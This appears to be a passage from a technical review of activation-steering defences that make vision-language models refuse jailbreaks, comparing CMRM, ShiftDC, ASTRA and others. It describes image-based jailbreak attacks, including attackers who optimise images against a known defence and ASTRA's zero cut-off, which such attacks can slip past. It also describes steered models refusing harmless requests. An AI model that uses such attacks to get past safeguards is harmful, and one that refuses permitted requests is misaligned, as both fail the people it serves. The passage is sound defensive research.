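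Zhang and colleagues used the same test, and their effects were large enough to detect with 100 prompts. In one comparison, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B each prompt with either a blank image or filler text of the same length. The model refused 33 prompts only with the image and one only with the text. If the image and the text were equally likely to cause a refusal, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about four in a billion.

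Rare refusals are harder to measure. If a steered model refuses none of 100 ordinary questions, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would refuse none of 100 questions about one time in twenty. Reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with separate samples takes roughly 2,300 questions per condition. No steering test described so far counts refusals on that many ordinary image questions.

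A large sample can still be misleading if it isn't representative. Zhang and colleagues initially used the first 100 prompts in the OR-Bench file, then noticed that the file is sorted by topic and that their sample covered only deception and harassment. They repeated the test with 30 prompts from each of the ten topics and concluded that the first sample had understated the loss of usefulness.

Randomness in the model also affects the results. Wang and colleagues ran MiniGPT-4 at a temperature of 1, so its answers can vary between runs, and some results would change on a second run even without steering. Goyal and Daumé averaged over three runs, used 500 queries for most tests and marked which differences were significant. Their jailbreak test has 2,500 prompts, but these combine 25 prefixes with 100 harmful requests, so they provide less information than 2,500 unrelated prompts would.

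Safety tests can be small as well. *SafeSteer* (2025) evaluates a steering method on 40 requests about illegal activity, using seven kinds of attack, so a single request changes the attack success rate for each kind by 2.5 percentage points.

### Trade-off curves

Every steering method has at least one setting that can be adjusted to make the model refuse more, such as the strength in constant steering or the threshold on the risk score in AutoSteer. Plotting the harmless score against the ASR for many values of that setting gives a trade-off curve, with the unsteered model at one end and a model that refuses everything at the other. A paper that reports results for only one value shows a single point on that curve.

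Park and colleagues published a short curve for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They moved the activations of every request a fixed fraction of the way towards the model's average activation on 50 harmful text requests, and compared this with MoRAS, which sets the fraction separately for each request. SPA-VL contains 265 harmful requests with images, and FigStep contains 500 in which the image shows the harmful request as typed text.

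| Fraction moved | ASR on SPA-VL | ASR on FigStep | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 59.3% | 30.5 |
| 0.25 | 38.1% | 56.4% | 30.1 |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 0.6% | 23.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 6.2 |
| Set for each request (MoRAS) | 7.6% | 2.8% | 30.5 |

A fair comparison with MoRAS uses the fixed version at the strength where the two have the same ASR. Results at 0.25 alone would have made the fixed version look barely protective but also barely damaging to usefulness, while results at 0.75 alone would have made it look safe but severely damaging.

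No row of the table has that strength, but linear interpolation between the rows gives an estimate. On SPA-VL, the fixed version reaches an ASR of 7.6% at a strength between 0.5 and 0.75, where its MM-Vet score would be about 13. MoRAS scores 30.5, an advantage of roughly 17 points. On FigStep, the fixed version reaches 2.8% just below 0.5, with an MM-Vet score of about 24, so the advantage shrinks to about 6 points. These estimates are crude, particularly on FigStep, where the ASR falls sharply between 0.25 and 0.5 and results at untested strengths could change the estimate.

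Comparing two published points from different methods is riskier. In Park and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, AutoSteer reduced the ASR on SPA-VL to 8.3% and refused 62.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. ASTRA left the ASR at 41.5% and refused 5.4%. AutoSteer might be the better or the worse defence, or the two might lie at different points on much the same trade-off curve. Testing ASTRA at a higher strength, or AutoSteer at a higher threshold, would help to show which is true.

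The choice of attack for tuning can also favor one method over another. Park and colleagues selected ASTRA's layer and strength by its ASR on FigStep, while they examined AutoSteer's threshold on SPA-VL and kept the original value. Of the five attacks in their main results, ASTRA did best on FigStep and AutoSteer did best on SPA-VL. On FigStep the ranking reverses, with ASTRA at 14.2% ASR and AutoSteer at 55.0%. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if each method's setting suited the attack used to examine it.

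To compare methods at equal ASR, researchers would fix a set of attacks, a judge and a target ASR, such as 10%. For each method, they would use the validation set to find the setting that just reaches the target, then run that setting once on the test questions and record refusals and errors on harmless requests, with paired intervals. They would repeat this for a few other targets, because one method may cause fewer refusals and errors than another at 20% ASR but more at 5%. If a method never reaches the target, they would report that. With 110 harmful requests, an ASR of 10% has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the methods' ASRs can only be matched approximately.

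The target should also reflect the attacker one has in mind. ASTRA's ASR on Qwen2-VL was 6.06% when Wang and colleagues optimised the images against the undefended model, and 58.16% when they optimised them against the steered model. A method's trade-off can therefore look good against one attack and poor against the other, even though its harmless score is the same.

Some papers publish sweeps over steering strength. Wang and colleagues plot toxicity and MM-Vet scores against strength for ASTRA and for constant steering. Zhu and colleagues plot the same measures for NullSteer, along with attack success rate. Both sweeps use MM-Vet to measure performance on harmless inputs. Given AutoSteer's results on MM-Vet and XSTest, false refusals could rise steeply even if MM-Vet scores stay flat.

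### Efficacy and specificity

Goyal and Daumé offer a vocabulary for these problems, from work on text models. Efficacy is whether steering changes the behaviour it targets. Specificity is whether it leaves everything else alone, and they divide it into three parts. General specificity concerns unrelated abilities, such as fluency or arithmetic. Control specificity concerns behaviour close to the target that ought to stay the same. Robust specificity asks whether that neighbouring behaviour still holds when the inputs change in kind. For each they compute

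Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model),

where m is the relevant score and a large negative Δ means damage.

One study tests the reverse of refusal steering, using a vector to make an overcautious model comply more with harmless requests that sound harmful, and checks whether the model still refuses harmful ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with a difference of means raised compliance with the harmless requests from 84% to 92%. Accuracy on general knowledge and arithmetic did not change significantly, nor did the share of safe answers to plain harmful requests, which went from 97% to 93%. But when a jailbreak prompt preceded the same harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell from 55% to 27%. All five steering methods weakened resistance to jailbreaks on all four models, including versions trained to keep refusing harmful requests.

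Their explanation is that the activations of jailbroken harmful requests lie much closer to those of harmless requests than the activations of plain harmful requests do, so a vector that encourages compliance in the harmless region also encourages it for jailbroken requests. The reverse could happen when steering adds refusal to a VLM. A harmless request whose picture or wording puts its activations near those of harmful requests would also be pushed toward refusal.

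Papers on refusal steering in vision-language models measure efficacy as a reduction in attack success rate. They use MM-Vet, MMBench and ScienceQA to measure general specificity, which is whether the model keeps its general abilities. Control specificity means the model still answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and papers usually test it with XSTest or OR-Bench, which are both text benchmarks. Robust specificity means the model still does so when harmless requests arrive in unfamiliar forms, and papers hardly test it. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that eight checked general abilities in some way, two checked control specificity, and none checked robust specificity.

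Researchers vary the harmful inputs they test but neglect to vary the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues tried ASTRA on typed-text images, on other perturbation methods and on text-only attacks that had played no part in building the vector, but their harmless tests were not varied in the same way. One way to vary them would be to send each XSTest prompt to the steered and unsteered models, both alone and with an unrelated photograph, and to repeat this with several photographs. Subtracting the unsteered model's refusals from the steered model's in each condition would show whether steering adds more refusals when a picture is present. 250 prompts would be enough to detect an effect as large as the ones Zhang and colleagues found.

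## Steering every input with the same strength

Constant steering applies one vector at one strength, both chosen by the operator, to every request. It is the baseline for most methods that adjust the strength to the input. Its unwanted effects on harmless requests follow largely from geometry.

### Why harmless requests move as far as harmful ones

Take a harmful request with activation h₁ and a harmless one with activation h₂. After steering, the difference between them is

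(h₁ + λr) − (h₂ + λr) = h₁ − h₂,

the same as before. Constant steering therefore can't help the model tell the two requests apart. It has the same effect as moving the boundary between answering and refusing by a distance λ‖r‖ towards the answering side. The model then refuses every request that the boundary has passed, harmful or not. Subtracting a harmful direction at a fixed strength has the same property.

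The number of harmless requests that the boundary lets through depends on how close they are to the harmful ones. In the earlier two-number example, the model refuses when an activation scores above 3.3. Suppose that harmful requests with images score 2.2 on average and harmless ones 1.4, and that each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Increase in every score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
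|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 13% |
| 2.0 | 87% | 55% |
| 2.5 | 96% | 77% |

These numbers are invented, and a wider gap would change them a lot. If the harmless requests averaged −1, an increase of 2.5 would make the model refuse only about 1% of them. But the gap may well be narrow in practice, since Zou and colleagues could separate safe from unsafe image requests with only about 65% accuracy in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B.

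The geometry also predicts which harmless requests the model will start refusing first. A moderate shift should cause refusals of requests near the boundary, such as a question about killing weeds, but not of a question about the colour of a bus. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern without steering, when a blank image increased refusals of alarming-sounding prompts but hardly affected neutral ones. They interpret it as a shifted threshold rather than general caution. *Steering to Say No (2026)*, a paper on letting operators configure what a VLM refuses, raises a similar objection, that steering every input alike may make the model refuse requests the operator meant to allow.

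At high strength, steering can make the model repeat itself, produce nonsense, or answer every question with the same stock phrase. The activations (2, 1) and (1, 1) from the example point 18 degrees apart. With λ = 10 they become (42, 31) and (41, 31), which are less than one degree apart. Each layer rescales a vector before using it, so the vector's direction matters more than its length, and the remaining layers now receive nearly the same input for both requests. They also received few activations like these in training.

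Steering can lower accuracy even when the model refuses nothing. In a text-only experiment, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) held one refusal-related feature of Phi-3 Mini at a fixed high value. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.80% to 58.62%, although the model refused none of the questions.

A defence can also push every input the same way without editing activations. AdaShield puts a safety instruction in front of each request. Zou and colleagues compared activations with and without the instruction and found that, at most layers, the instruction moved both safe and unsafe inputs towards the unsafe side. They attribute rejections of harmless requests to this uniform push. The MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 27.2 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 40.9 to 29.1 on Qwen-VL-7B, but these scores can't show how much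 of the loss came from refusals.

### Constant against adaptive steering

Wang and colleagues compared constant steering with ASTRA's adaptive steering, which moves an activation further the better it matches the harmful direction. They tested both methods on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL with a range of coefficients. They measured safety by the toxicity of the models' continuations on images with the smallest perturbation they used, and performance on harmless inputs by MM-Vet scores.

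As the coefficient grows, constant steering defends well against the attack but lowers the MM-Vet score. Adaptive steering keeps toxicity low and lowers MM-Vet much less, on both models. Wang and colleagues report these results only as curves and verbal descriptions, so the comparison is better evidence of which method does better than of how large the gap is.

The coefficient α means different things in the two sets of curves. Constant steering moves every activation by exactly α. Adaptive steering multiplies α by the degree of match and by the activation's length, so the same α can move activations by very different amounts. A fair comparison therefore uses MM-Vet scores at equal toxicity rather than equal α. At high strength, low toxicity is also weak evidence of a good defence, because garbled text is rarely toxic.

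The vector in this sweep came from perturbed images and represents harmful compliance. Wang and colleagues separately claim that refusal vectors raise refusal rates on all inputs and so make the model less useful. They found that a refusal vector cut the ASR from 44.55% to 20.00% on MiniGPT-4 and from 51.82% to 23.64% on LLaVA-1.5, again at the smallest perturbation. But their tests on harmless inputs cover only the original models and ASTRA, and for the claim about usefulness they rely on Arditi and colleagues' work on text models.

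Better evidence comes from D'Incà and colleagues' captioning test on Gemma 3 and Park and colleagues' fixed-fraction steering, which both showed large losses on harmless requests. Park and colleagues' update differs slightly from constant steering because it moves distant activations further than near ones. With the fraction set to one half, it halves the difference between any two requests' activations, which may add to the damage.

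### Moving image requests back towards text

Liu and colleagues' method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), uses a different kind of vector. It estimates how the presence of an image alone changes an activation, not how refused requests differ from answered ones. They reason that an image moves the activation out of the region where the language model learned to refuse, so reversing that shift should restore the refusals the model already gives to text-only requests.

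The correction is

h\* = h + α(h_text − h_corrupted image).

Here h is the activation for the request with its real image, h_text is the activation for the same words alone, and h_corrupted image is the activation for the words with a meaningless image, such as a blank one. With a meaningless image, the difference between h_text and h_corrupted image should capture the effect of having any image at all, and whatever the real image adds beyond that stays in h\*. The steering strength α runs in the derivation from 0, for an activation that the image hasn't displaced, to 1, for one that it has displaced fully. A later equation in the paper subtracts the difference, which would push activations further from text, but the derivation and the plots of steered activations both support adding it.

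In the two-number example, the harmful image request is at (2, 1). Suppose its text alone gives (5, 3) and its text with a blank image gives (2.5, 0.5), a difference of (2.5, 2.5). With α = 1, the activation becomes (4.5, 3.5) and scores 5.7, close to the refused average of 5.8. With α = 2, it becomes (7, 6) and scores 9.2, well above the score of any text input.

A shift of this kind could in principle let the model keep answering harmless requests. If a harmless request scores 0.8 as text and the image moves it by the same (−2.5, −2.5), its score falls to −2.7, and the correction returns it to 0.8, where the model still answers. But the correction overshoots when an image moves a request by less than the correction moves it back. It would move the harmless photo question at (1, 1) to (3.5, 3.5), where the question would score 4.9 and the model would refuse it.

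The displacement caused by the image seems to vary. Zou and colleagues measured how closely it aligned with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was above 0.7 for harmful requests that got past the model's refusals and below 0.2 for those the model refused.

CMRM has two versions. The dataset-level version computes the difference for many calibration requests at each layer and keeps the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. Every request then gets the same vector. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted the average first, as standard principal component analysis does. Doing so would remove the shift that all images share. The sample-level version computes the difference separately for each request, so it adapts to how far the image moved that request, but it needs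 two more runs of the model, one with text alone and one with the meaningless image. Neither version checks whether the request is harmful.

Liu and colleagues tested both on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on ShareGPT4V, a VLM built on the same family of language models. The last two columns show results on harmless tests.

| Model | Steering | Unsafe rate, VLSafe | Unsafe rate, jailbreak prompts | LLaVA-Bench (COCO) | ScienceQA |
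|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 61.53% | 21.52% | 79.20 | 68.03 |
| | Dataset-level | 5.41% | 8.33% | 78.70 | 65.89 |
| | Sample-level | 3.15% | 4.55% | 77.30 | 66.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 31.80% | 12.42% | 89.70 | 73.10 |
| | Dataset-level | 4.95% | 4.92% | 90.50 | 73.20 |
| | Sample-level | 0.79% | 3.03% | 89.60 | 72.65 |
| ShareGPT4V | None | 57.09% | 19.32% | 92.30 | 66.73 |
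| | Dataset-level | 1.91% | 3.79% | 90.10 | 65.24 |
| | Sample-level | 1.46% | 1.14% | 91.40 | 66.13 |

The safety gains are large on all three models. Scores on harmless inputs barely change on the 13B model and drop by up to about two points on the others. If Liu and colleagues used ScienceQA's standard test split of 4,241 questions, the 2.14-point drop on LLaVA-1.5-7B is about 90 questions, which is more than chance would usually produce. Some ScienceQA questions have no picture, so if the software steered only the questions with pictures, the drop on those was larger than the average. LLaVA-Bench is too small for differences of a point or two to mean much.

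Liu and colleagues did not count false refusals or test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The drop in ScienceQA could therefore come from refusals, mistakes or both.

One published example suggests what the failures could look like. A user sends a photograph of a skier and asks how to use skis to hurt people. Unsteered, LLaVA-1.5-7B recommends reckless skiing. With the dataset-level vector, it gives general advice on skiing responsibly at α = 1, but at α = 2 it says only that it is not sure about something. With the sample-level vector, it explains at α = 0.7 that hurting others is wrong, but at α = 1 it replies, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." A judge that looks for harm would pass all four steered replies. Yet the replies at the higher strength of each vector suggest that the model has lost track of the question, and the same failure on a harmless question would leave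 the user without an answer.

Liu and colleagues chose α by its effect on safety. The dataset-level version did consistently well at α = 1 across models and datasets. On ShareGPT4V, the unsafe rate for VLSafe dropped sharply between α = 0.7 and 0.9 and settled near 2% at 1. They warn that values above 1 make the model too conservative to be useful, and in their plots the activations at α = 2 land well outside the text-only region. They support the warning with examples but don't report scores on harmless inputs for each α, so it is unclear whether 0.8 would have kept most of the safety with less harm to performance on those inputs.

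They also varied which layers were steered. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, steering all 32 layers gave an unsafe rate of 4.32% on VLSafe, compared with 10.18% for layers 4 to 28 and 16.94% for layers 5 to 24. ShareGPT4V was less sensitive, with rates of 1.91%, 2.25% and 3.49% for the same settings. They again measured only safety, although steering fewer layers might well do less harm to ordinary answers. The difference at layer 20 already includes most of what the image did at layers 1 to 19, and a correction made at an early layer carries forward, so correcting in full at every layer may correct for the same displacement several times. This could help explain why α = 2 does so much damage.

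The calibration set for the main results contained a fifth of each harmful dataset and some samples from LLaVA-Bench, which is also one of the harmless tests. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues built the vector from VLSafe alone and fixed α at 1. The jailbreak prompts are the fair test of this vector because they weren't used to build it. The unsafe rates on them were 6.06%, 5.45% and 6.82% for the three models in the table's order, still far below the unsteered rates. LLaVA-1.5-7B's ScienceQA score recovered to 67.77, and its LLaVA-Bench score rose to 82.90, above the unsteered model's. ShareGPT4V did worse on both harmful and harmless inputs, with 8.90% unsafe on VLSafe and 64.53 on ScienceQA. The loss on harmless tasks therefore depends on the calibration set as well as on α, and the best set differed between models.

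### Correcting only the safety-relevant part

Zou and colleagues object that CMRM removes the image's influence without separating its effect on safety from what the model needs to understand the picture. Their method, Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration (ShiftDC), tries to separate the two. Like CMRM, it applies to every image request, but how far it moves an activation depends on the request.

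ShiftDC needs a safety direction for each layer, which Zou and colleagues compute in advance as

s = (mean activation of safe text requests) − (mean activation of unsafe text requests).

The safe examples come from LLaVA's own training instructions and the unsafe ones from eight clearly harmful scenarios in MM-SafetyBench, with captions in place of the images. When a user sends a request, the model first writes a caption of the image with the request in view. The software then runs the request twice, once with the image and once with the caption, and takes the difference m = h_image − h_caption at each steered layer. Only the part of m that lies along s is removed:

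h′ = h_image − (m·s / ‖s‖²) s.

This step gives the activation the same component along s as the captioned version. It does not change the components orthogonal to s, where Zou and colleagues expect the visual detail to remain.

In the two-number example, s points opposite to the refusal vector, so s = (−4, −3). Suppose the harmful image request at (2, 1) has a captioned version at (5, 2), which scores 5.2. Then m = (−3, −1), its part along s is (−2.4, −1.8), and h′ = (4.4, 2.8), which also scores 5.2, so the model refuses. Suppose the harmless photo question at (1, 1) has a captioned version at (2, 0), which scores 1.6. The correction raises the question's score from 1.4 to 1.6, and the model still answers. The correction raised the harmful request's score by 3.0 and the harmless one's by 0.2, whereas a constant shift would have raised both by the same amount.

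On MM-SafetyBench with typed words in the image, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR from 69.3% to 39.7%. Over the eight clearly harmful scenarios, the mean ASR fell from 52.7% to 9.6%. Over the other five, which include legal opinions, financial advice and health questions, it fell only from 96.0% to 87.9%, and nearly all of that drop came from political lobbying. The benchmark counts answers in these five scenarios as failures, but many people would consider the questions legitimate. The model still answered most of them, which is some incidental evidence that ShiftDC doesn't make it refuse sensitive questions in general.

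Zou and colleagues report results for harmless use on MM-Vet and MME. MME has 2,374 yes-or-no questions, with separate scores for perception (out of 2,000) and cognition (out of 800). The last column gives the result of their "false alarm" test on MM-Vet, which is the change in the share of harmless requests that the model labels harmful.

| Model | MME perception | MME cognition | MM-Vet | Change in false alarms, MM-Vet |
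|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1507.4 → 1507.4 | 355.7 → 356.2 | 30.5 → 30.4 | −0.4 points |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 1566.4 → 1565.8 | 376.4 → 373.7 | 33.9 → 33.7 | +1.6 points |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 1481.4 → 1482.4 | 346.2 → 347.1 | 20.4 → 20.5 | 0.0 points |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 1481.5 → 1481.5 | 347.1 → 347.1 | 40.9 → 39.7 | 0.0 points |

These losses are much smaller than the same models' losses under AdaShield. The method also does better than discarding the image and keeping only the caption, which reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score to 25.4. Keeping the part of the activation orthogonal to s therefore seems to preserve detail that a caption loses.

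In the false-alarm test, Zou and colleagues gave the steered model each harmless request and asked it whether the request was "harmful, unsafe and unethical", yes or no. This doesn't measure false refusals, because a model can answer a request it calls harmful or refuse one it calls safe. The largest rise in false alarms was 1.6 percentage points, or three or four of MM-Vet's 218 questions. The test also used only MME, MM-Vet and a sample of LLaVA's training instructions, and few questions of that kind lie near the boundary between harmless and harmful, where a shift can cause errors. These results don't show how ShiftDC handles a toy gun or a recipe that calls for a blowtorch.

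ShiftDC's formula gives an image request the safety position of its captioned version, so the method should inherit any excess caution the model shows in text. If the model would refuse the caption and question together, ShiftDC pushes the image request towards refusal as well. When an image has moved an activation towards refusal, as a blank image may do in Qwen3-VL-8B, ShiftDC would move it back and could reduce false refusals. In such a model, CMRM's vector might point away from refusal and weaken it. Zou et al. and Liu et al. tested only models from 2023 and early 2024, so neither possibility has been checked.

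The choice of layers also matters for ShiftDC, but differently than for CMRM. Correcting all 32 layers gave the highest attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench, and starting from the middle layers gave the lowest. Zou and colleagues suggest that the early layers don't yet have a clear safety direction to project onto. CMRM doesn't use such a direction, which may be why it can use every layer.

The caption slows each request because the model must write it before answering. *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Token Reweighting* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety-relevant shift without a caption and corrects it by adjusting the stored information about earlier tokens that the model consults as it writes.

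ShiftDC's assumption that the rest of the image's shift doesn't affect safety is a harder problem. Guo and colleagues got models to comply with fewer harmful requests by subtracting a drift vector perpendicular to the refusal direction, which is the kind of component ShiftDC leaves in place. They used newer models and computed their directions differently, so the two results may be compatible. But if part of the perpendicular shift does weaken refusal, removing it as well could make the model safer and might also remove some of the visual detail that ShiftDC was built to keep.

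## Steering in proportion to the match with a harmful direction

ShiftDC adjusts its correction to each request, but the model has to write a caption first. ASTRA, from Wang and colleagues, needs no extra text. It moves each activation away from a harmful direction computed in advance. It moves an activation further when the match with that direction is closer, and leaves it unchanged if the two don't align. If harmless requests rarely align with the harmful direction, ASTRA will rarely alter them, whereas constant steering shifts every input.

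### How the gate works

Wang and colleagues derive the harmful direction v from their 16 perturbed images. They record the activations with an empty user request so that v isn't tied to particular harmful instructions. They use a single layer, the 14th in models with 7 billion weights and the 20th in models with 13 billion.

As the model writes its answer, the software takes each new token's activation h at that layer through four steps:

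1. It subtracts a fixed average activation h₀, which leaves h − h₀.
2. It computes the cosine of the angle between that difference and v: c = (h − h₀)·v / (‖h − h₀‖ ‖v‖).
3. It sets c to zero if c is negative.
4. It moves the activation against v: h′ = h − α · max(c, 0) · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The cosine c is positive when the angle between the activation and the harmful direction is less than 90°, zero when it is 90° and negative when it is greater. The last step multiplies by ‖h‖, the length of the activation, so αc is the size of the move as a fraction of that length.

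At α = 7, the strength that Wang and colleagues chose for Qwen2-VL, a cosine of 0.05 moves the activation against v by 7 × 0.05 = 35% of its length. A negative cosine, whether −0.05 or −0.9, doesn't move it at all. The table also includes a strength of 50, which a later study used for two other models.

| Cosine c | Move at α = 7 | Move at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Any negative value | None | None |
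| 0.01 | 7% of length | 50% of length |
| 0.05 | 35% | 250% |
| 0.15 | 105% | 750% |

### Why the average comes off first

Without h₀, the cosine would be a poor measure of harm. Wang and colleagues noticed that activations for different inputs may cluster around a point far from the origin. The points in such a cluster all lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so they make similar angles with v.

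Suppose that v points straight up, along (0, 1), and that activations cluster around (10, 10). A token from a harmful answer sits at (11, 11) and one from a harmless answer at (11, 9). Their cosines with v are 0.71 and 0.63, so the gate would steer both strongly. Subtracting (10, 10) leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1), with cosines of 0.71 and −0.71, so the gate steers only the harmful token. If the cluster were around (10, −10), both raw cosines would be negative and the gate would not steer even the harmful token. The direction v does not need this correction because it is a difference of two activations, so their shared offset cancels.

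To estimate h₀, Wang and colleagues gave the model 21 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, asked "What is the image about?" each time, and averaged the activations of the answer tokens. The main text refers to queries from "a large number of test data", but the supplement gives the number as 21.

The choice of question probably matters more than the number. Here h₀ is the centre of the activations for short descriptions of ordinary photographs. Other harmless requests, such as solving a sum on a blackboard or writing a poem about a picture, may produce activations some distance from that centre for reasons unrelated to harm. Whether those activations are shifted towards v or away from it is then partly due to chance.

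Removing h₀ weakened the defence in an ablation on Qwen2-VL. With the smallest perturbation, Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 6.06% with h₀ and 50.00% without it. They report no harmless scores for the version without h₀, so the idea that subtracting h₀ protects harmless requests is inferred from the geometry.

### Why only the answer is steered

ASTRA steers only the tokens that the model generates, not the prompt's activations. Wang and colleagues do not argue for this choice in detail, but it makes sense for harmless use, because the model processes the picture and the question exactly as it would without a defence. Steering the hundreds of visual tokens could damage that processing before the answer begins. The comparison with h₀ is also fairer, because h₀ comes from generated tokens too.

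The drawback is that the gate opens or stays closed separately at each token. It has a hundred or more chances to open during a detailed description of a photograph, but only one or two during the answer to a multiple-choice question. Each altered token also influences the ones that follow, so any damage should show up more in long answers than in short ones.

### How the gate can disturb harmless requests

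The method leaves an activation unchanged if its cosine with v is zero or negative, but steers it if the cosine is even slightly positive. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016 and is positive half the time. At α = 7, a positive cosine of that size moves an activation by 11% of its length. Real activations vary mainly along a few directions, so their cosines with v could well be larger.

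Small pushes in an arbitrary direction may have little effect. When Wang and colleagues replaced v with random noise, the ASR on Qwen2-VL fell only from 67.27% to 64.55%, a difference of three answers. Unlike noise, v captures the effect of a handful of images on the model, and part of that effect may overlap with what the model needs to describe a picture.

The formula also depends only on an activation's direction from h₀, not on its distance. For example, two activations of length 100 could both have c = 0.05, with one at a distance of 5 from h₀ and the other at 50. Their components along v, measured from h₀, are then 0.25 and 2.5. The gate moves both by 35 units, so a token close to the average gets the same push as one with ten times as much of the harmful component.

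That push is also much larger than the component it is meant to remove. Wang and colleagues describe ASTRA as removing harmful directions, but subtracting 35 from a component of 2.5 leaves −32.5, which points strongly the opposite way. This overshoot may be why the defence is strong. It also means that a weak, accidental match in a harmless answer causes a large change, which grows in proportion to α.

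### Harmless results in the original tests

Wang and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models on three harmless tests. The last row gives the smallest change a paired comparison could detect at these test sizes.

| Model | MM-Vet (100 questions) | MMBench (200 questions) | XSTest (250 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 19.40 → 20.62 | 35.90 → 35.82 | 87.60 → 87.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.62 → 30.55 | 72.94 → 73.23 | 98.00 → 98.80 |
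| Qwen2-VL | 49.13 → 48.66 | 78.00 → 78.69 | 73.60 → 74.00 |
| Smallest detectable change | 6.0 points | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |

None of the nine differences reaches the detectable size, but on MM-Vet that size is six points, nearly a fifth of LLaVA-1.5's score. The XSTest figures do rule out a large rise in false refusals on text prompts, at least refusals phrased as stock apologies.

The MMBench scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the answers are single letters and give the gate almost nothing to act on. Five of the six scores are not multiples of 0.5, as simple percentages of 200 questions would be. Wang and colleagues may have averaged over runs or question types, and in either case the three-point figure for the detectable change is approximate.

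Wang and colleagues also don't make clear which vector and strength produced the harmless scores. They built separate vectors for two types of attack and four sizes of perturbation, and on MiniGPT-4 they used α = 5 against one type and α = 7 against the other. The harmless table has only one ASTRA score per model. An operator would have to pick one vector and one strength for all requests, and would need the harmless score for that combination.

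### Safety gains, and an attacker who knows the defence

The safety gains are large by comparison. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR over the four perturbation sizes. In the last column, the attacker knows the model, the vector, h₀ and α, and optimises the images against the steered model.

| Model | No defence | ASTRA | ASTRA, attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 44.55–53.64% | 9.09–15.46% | 13.64–24.55% |
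| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.82–56.36% | 4.55–13.64% | 30.00–34.55% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.27–76.36% | 5.00–18.18% | 58.16–69.09% |

With 110 harmful requests per test, the differences in the third column are much larger than chance would explain. ASTRA also worked against attacks that were not used to build its vector. With one vector and one strength per model, it cut the ASR for pictures that combined typed words with an illustration from 43.25% to 8.75% on MiniGPT-4, from 55.00% to 25.00% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 61.25% to 40.00% on Qwen2-VL. Each of these tests used 80 requests.

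ASTRA protects much less against the informed attacker, lowering the ASR on Qwen2-VL by only 7 to 13 points. Wang and colleagues call this setting strong and often unrealistic, which is reasonable for a hosted model whose operator keeps the vector secret, but less so for an open model distributed with its defence. In the separate toxicity test, ASTRA was more effective under the informed attack, with scores of 9.27% to 24.56% on Qwen2-VL, against 50.50% to 55.59% without a defence. Zhu and colleagues ran similar informed attacks and also found that ASTRA lowered both toxicity and ASR.

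The cut-off at zero is a plausible reason for the weakness. If an image can produce a harmful answer while the cosine stays at or below zero, the steering term is zero at any strength α. Raising α would not stop such an attack and would only steer harmless requests with slightly positive cosines more strongly. The operator therefore can't always regain safety against an informed attacker by accepting worse results on harmless requests.

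### An independent sweep over layers and strengths

Park and colleagues tested ASTRA as a rival to their own method, so their results may be biased against it. They steered four models of about 7 billion weights each at layers 12, 14, 16 and 20, with a wide range of strengths. They measured safety by the ASR on FigStep and usefulness by the MM-Vet score. In every model, raising the strength α lowered both the ASR and the MM-Vet score. The best layer differed between models.

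They picked the setting with the lowest ASR among those that kept the loss of usefulness small, but didn't state how much usefulness they would give up for a given drop in ASR. For LLaVA-1.5-13B they skipped the sweep and ran the original code. The table gives the chosen settings and the results of the full evaluation.

| Model | Layer | α | ASR on FigStep | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
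| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 5 | 59.3% → 14.2% | 30.5 → 29.0 | 69.5 → 66.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 12 | 50 | 22.0% → 10.0% | 52.8 → 37.1 | 94.4 → 92.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 12 | 50 | 52.4% → 28.8% | 48.7 → 40.1 | 68.0 → 66.6 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 20 | 10 | 22.6% → 14.6% | 50.1 → 47.8 | 94.7 → 91.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Original code | Original code | 61.6% → 16.0% | 35.6 → 34.8 | 72.7 → 71.1 |

The chosen strengths differ by a factor of ten, although the four models in the sweep are about the same size. Wang and colleagues' rule of using layer 14 for 7B models did not hold for any of them. An operator who copied α and the layer from one model to another could end up with a barely defended or badly damaged model.

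The two largest losses come from the two models with α = 50. At that strength, a cosine of 0.02 moves an activation by its whole length, so the gate no longer protects tokens that match v only slightly. The cut-off at zero therefore fails to preserve harmless answers when steering is strong. A lower strength would have reduced ASTRA's 15.7-point loss on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but it would also have weakened the defense.

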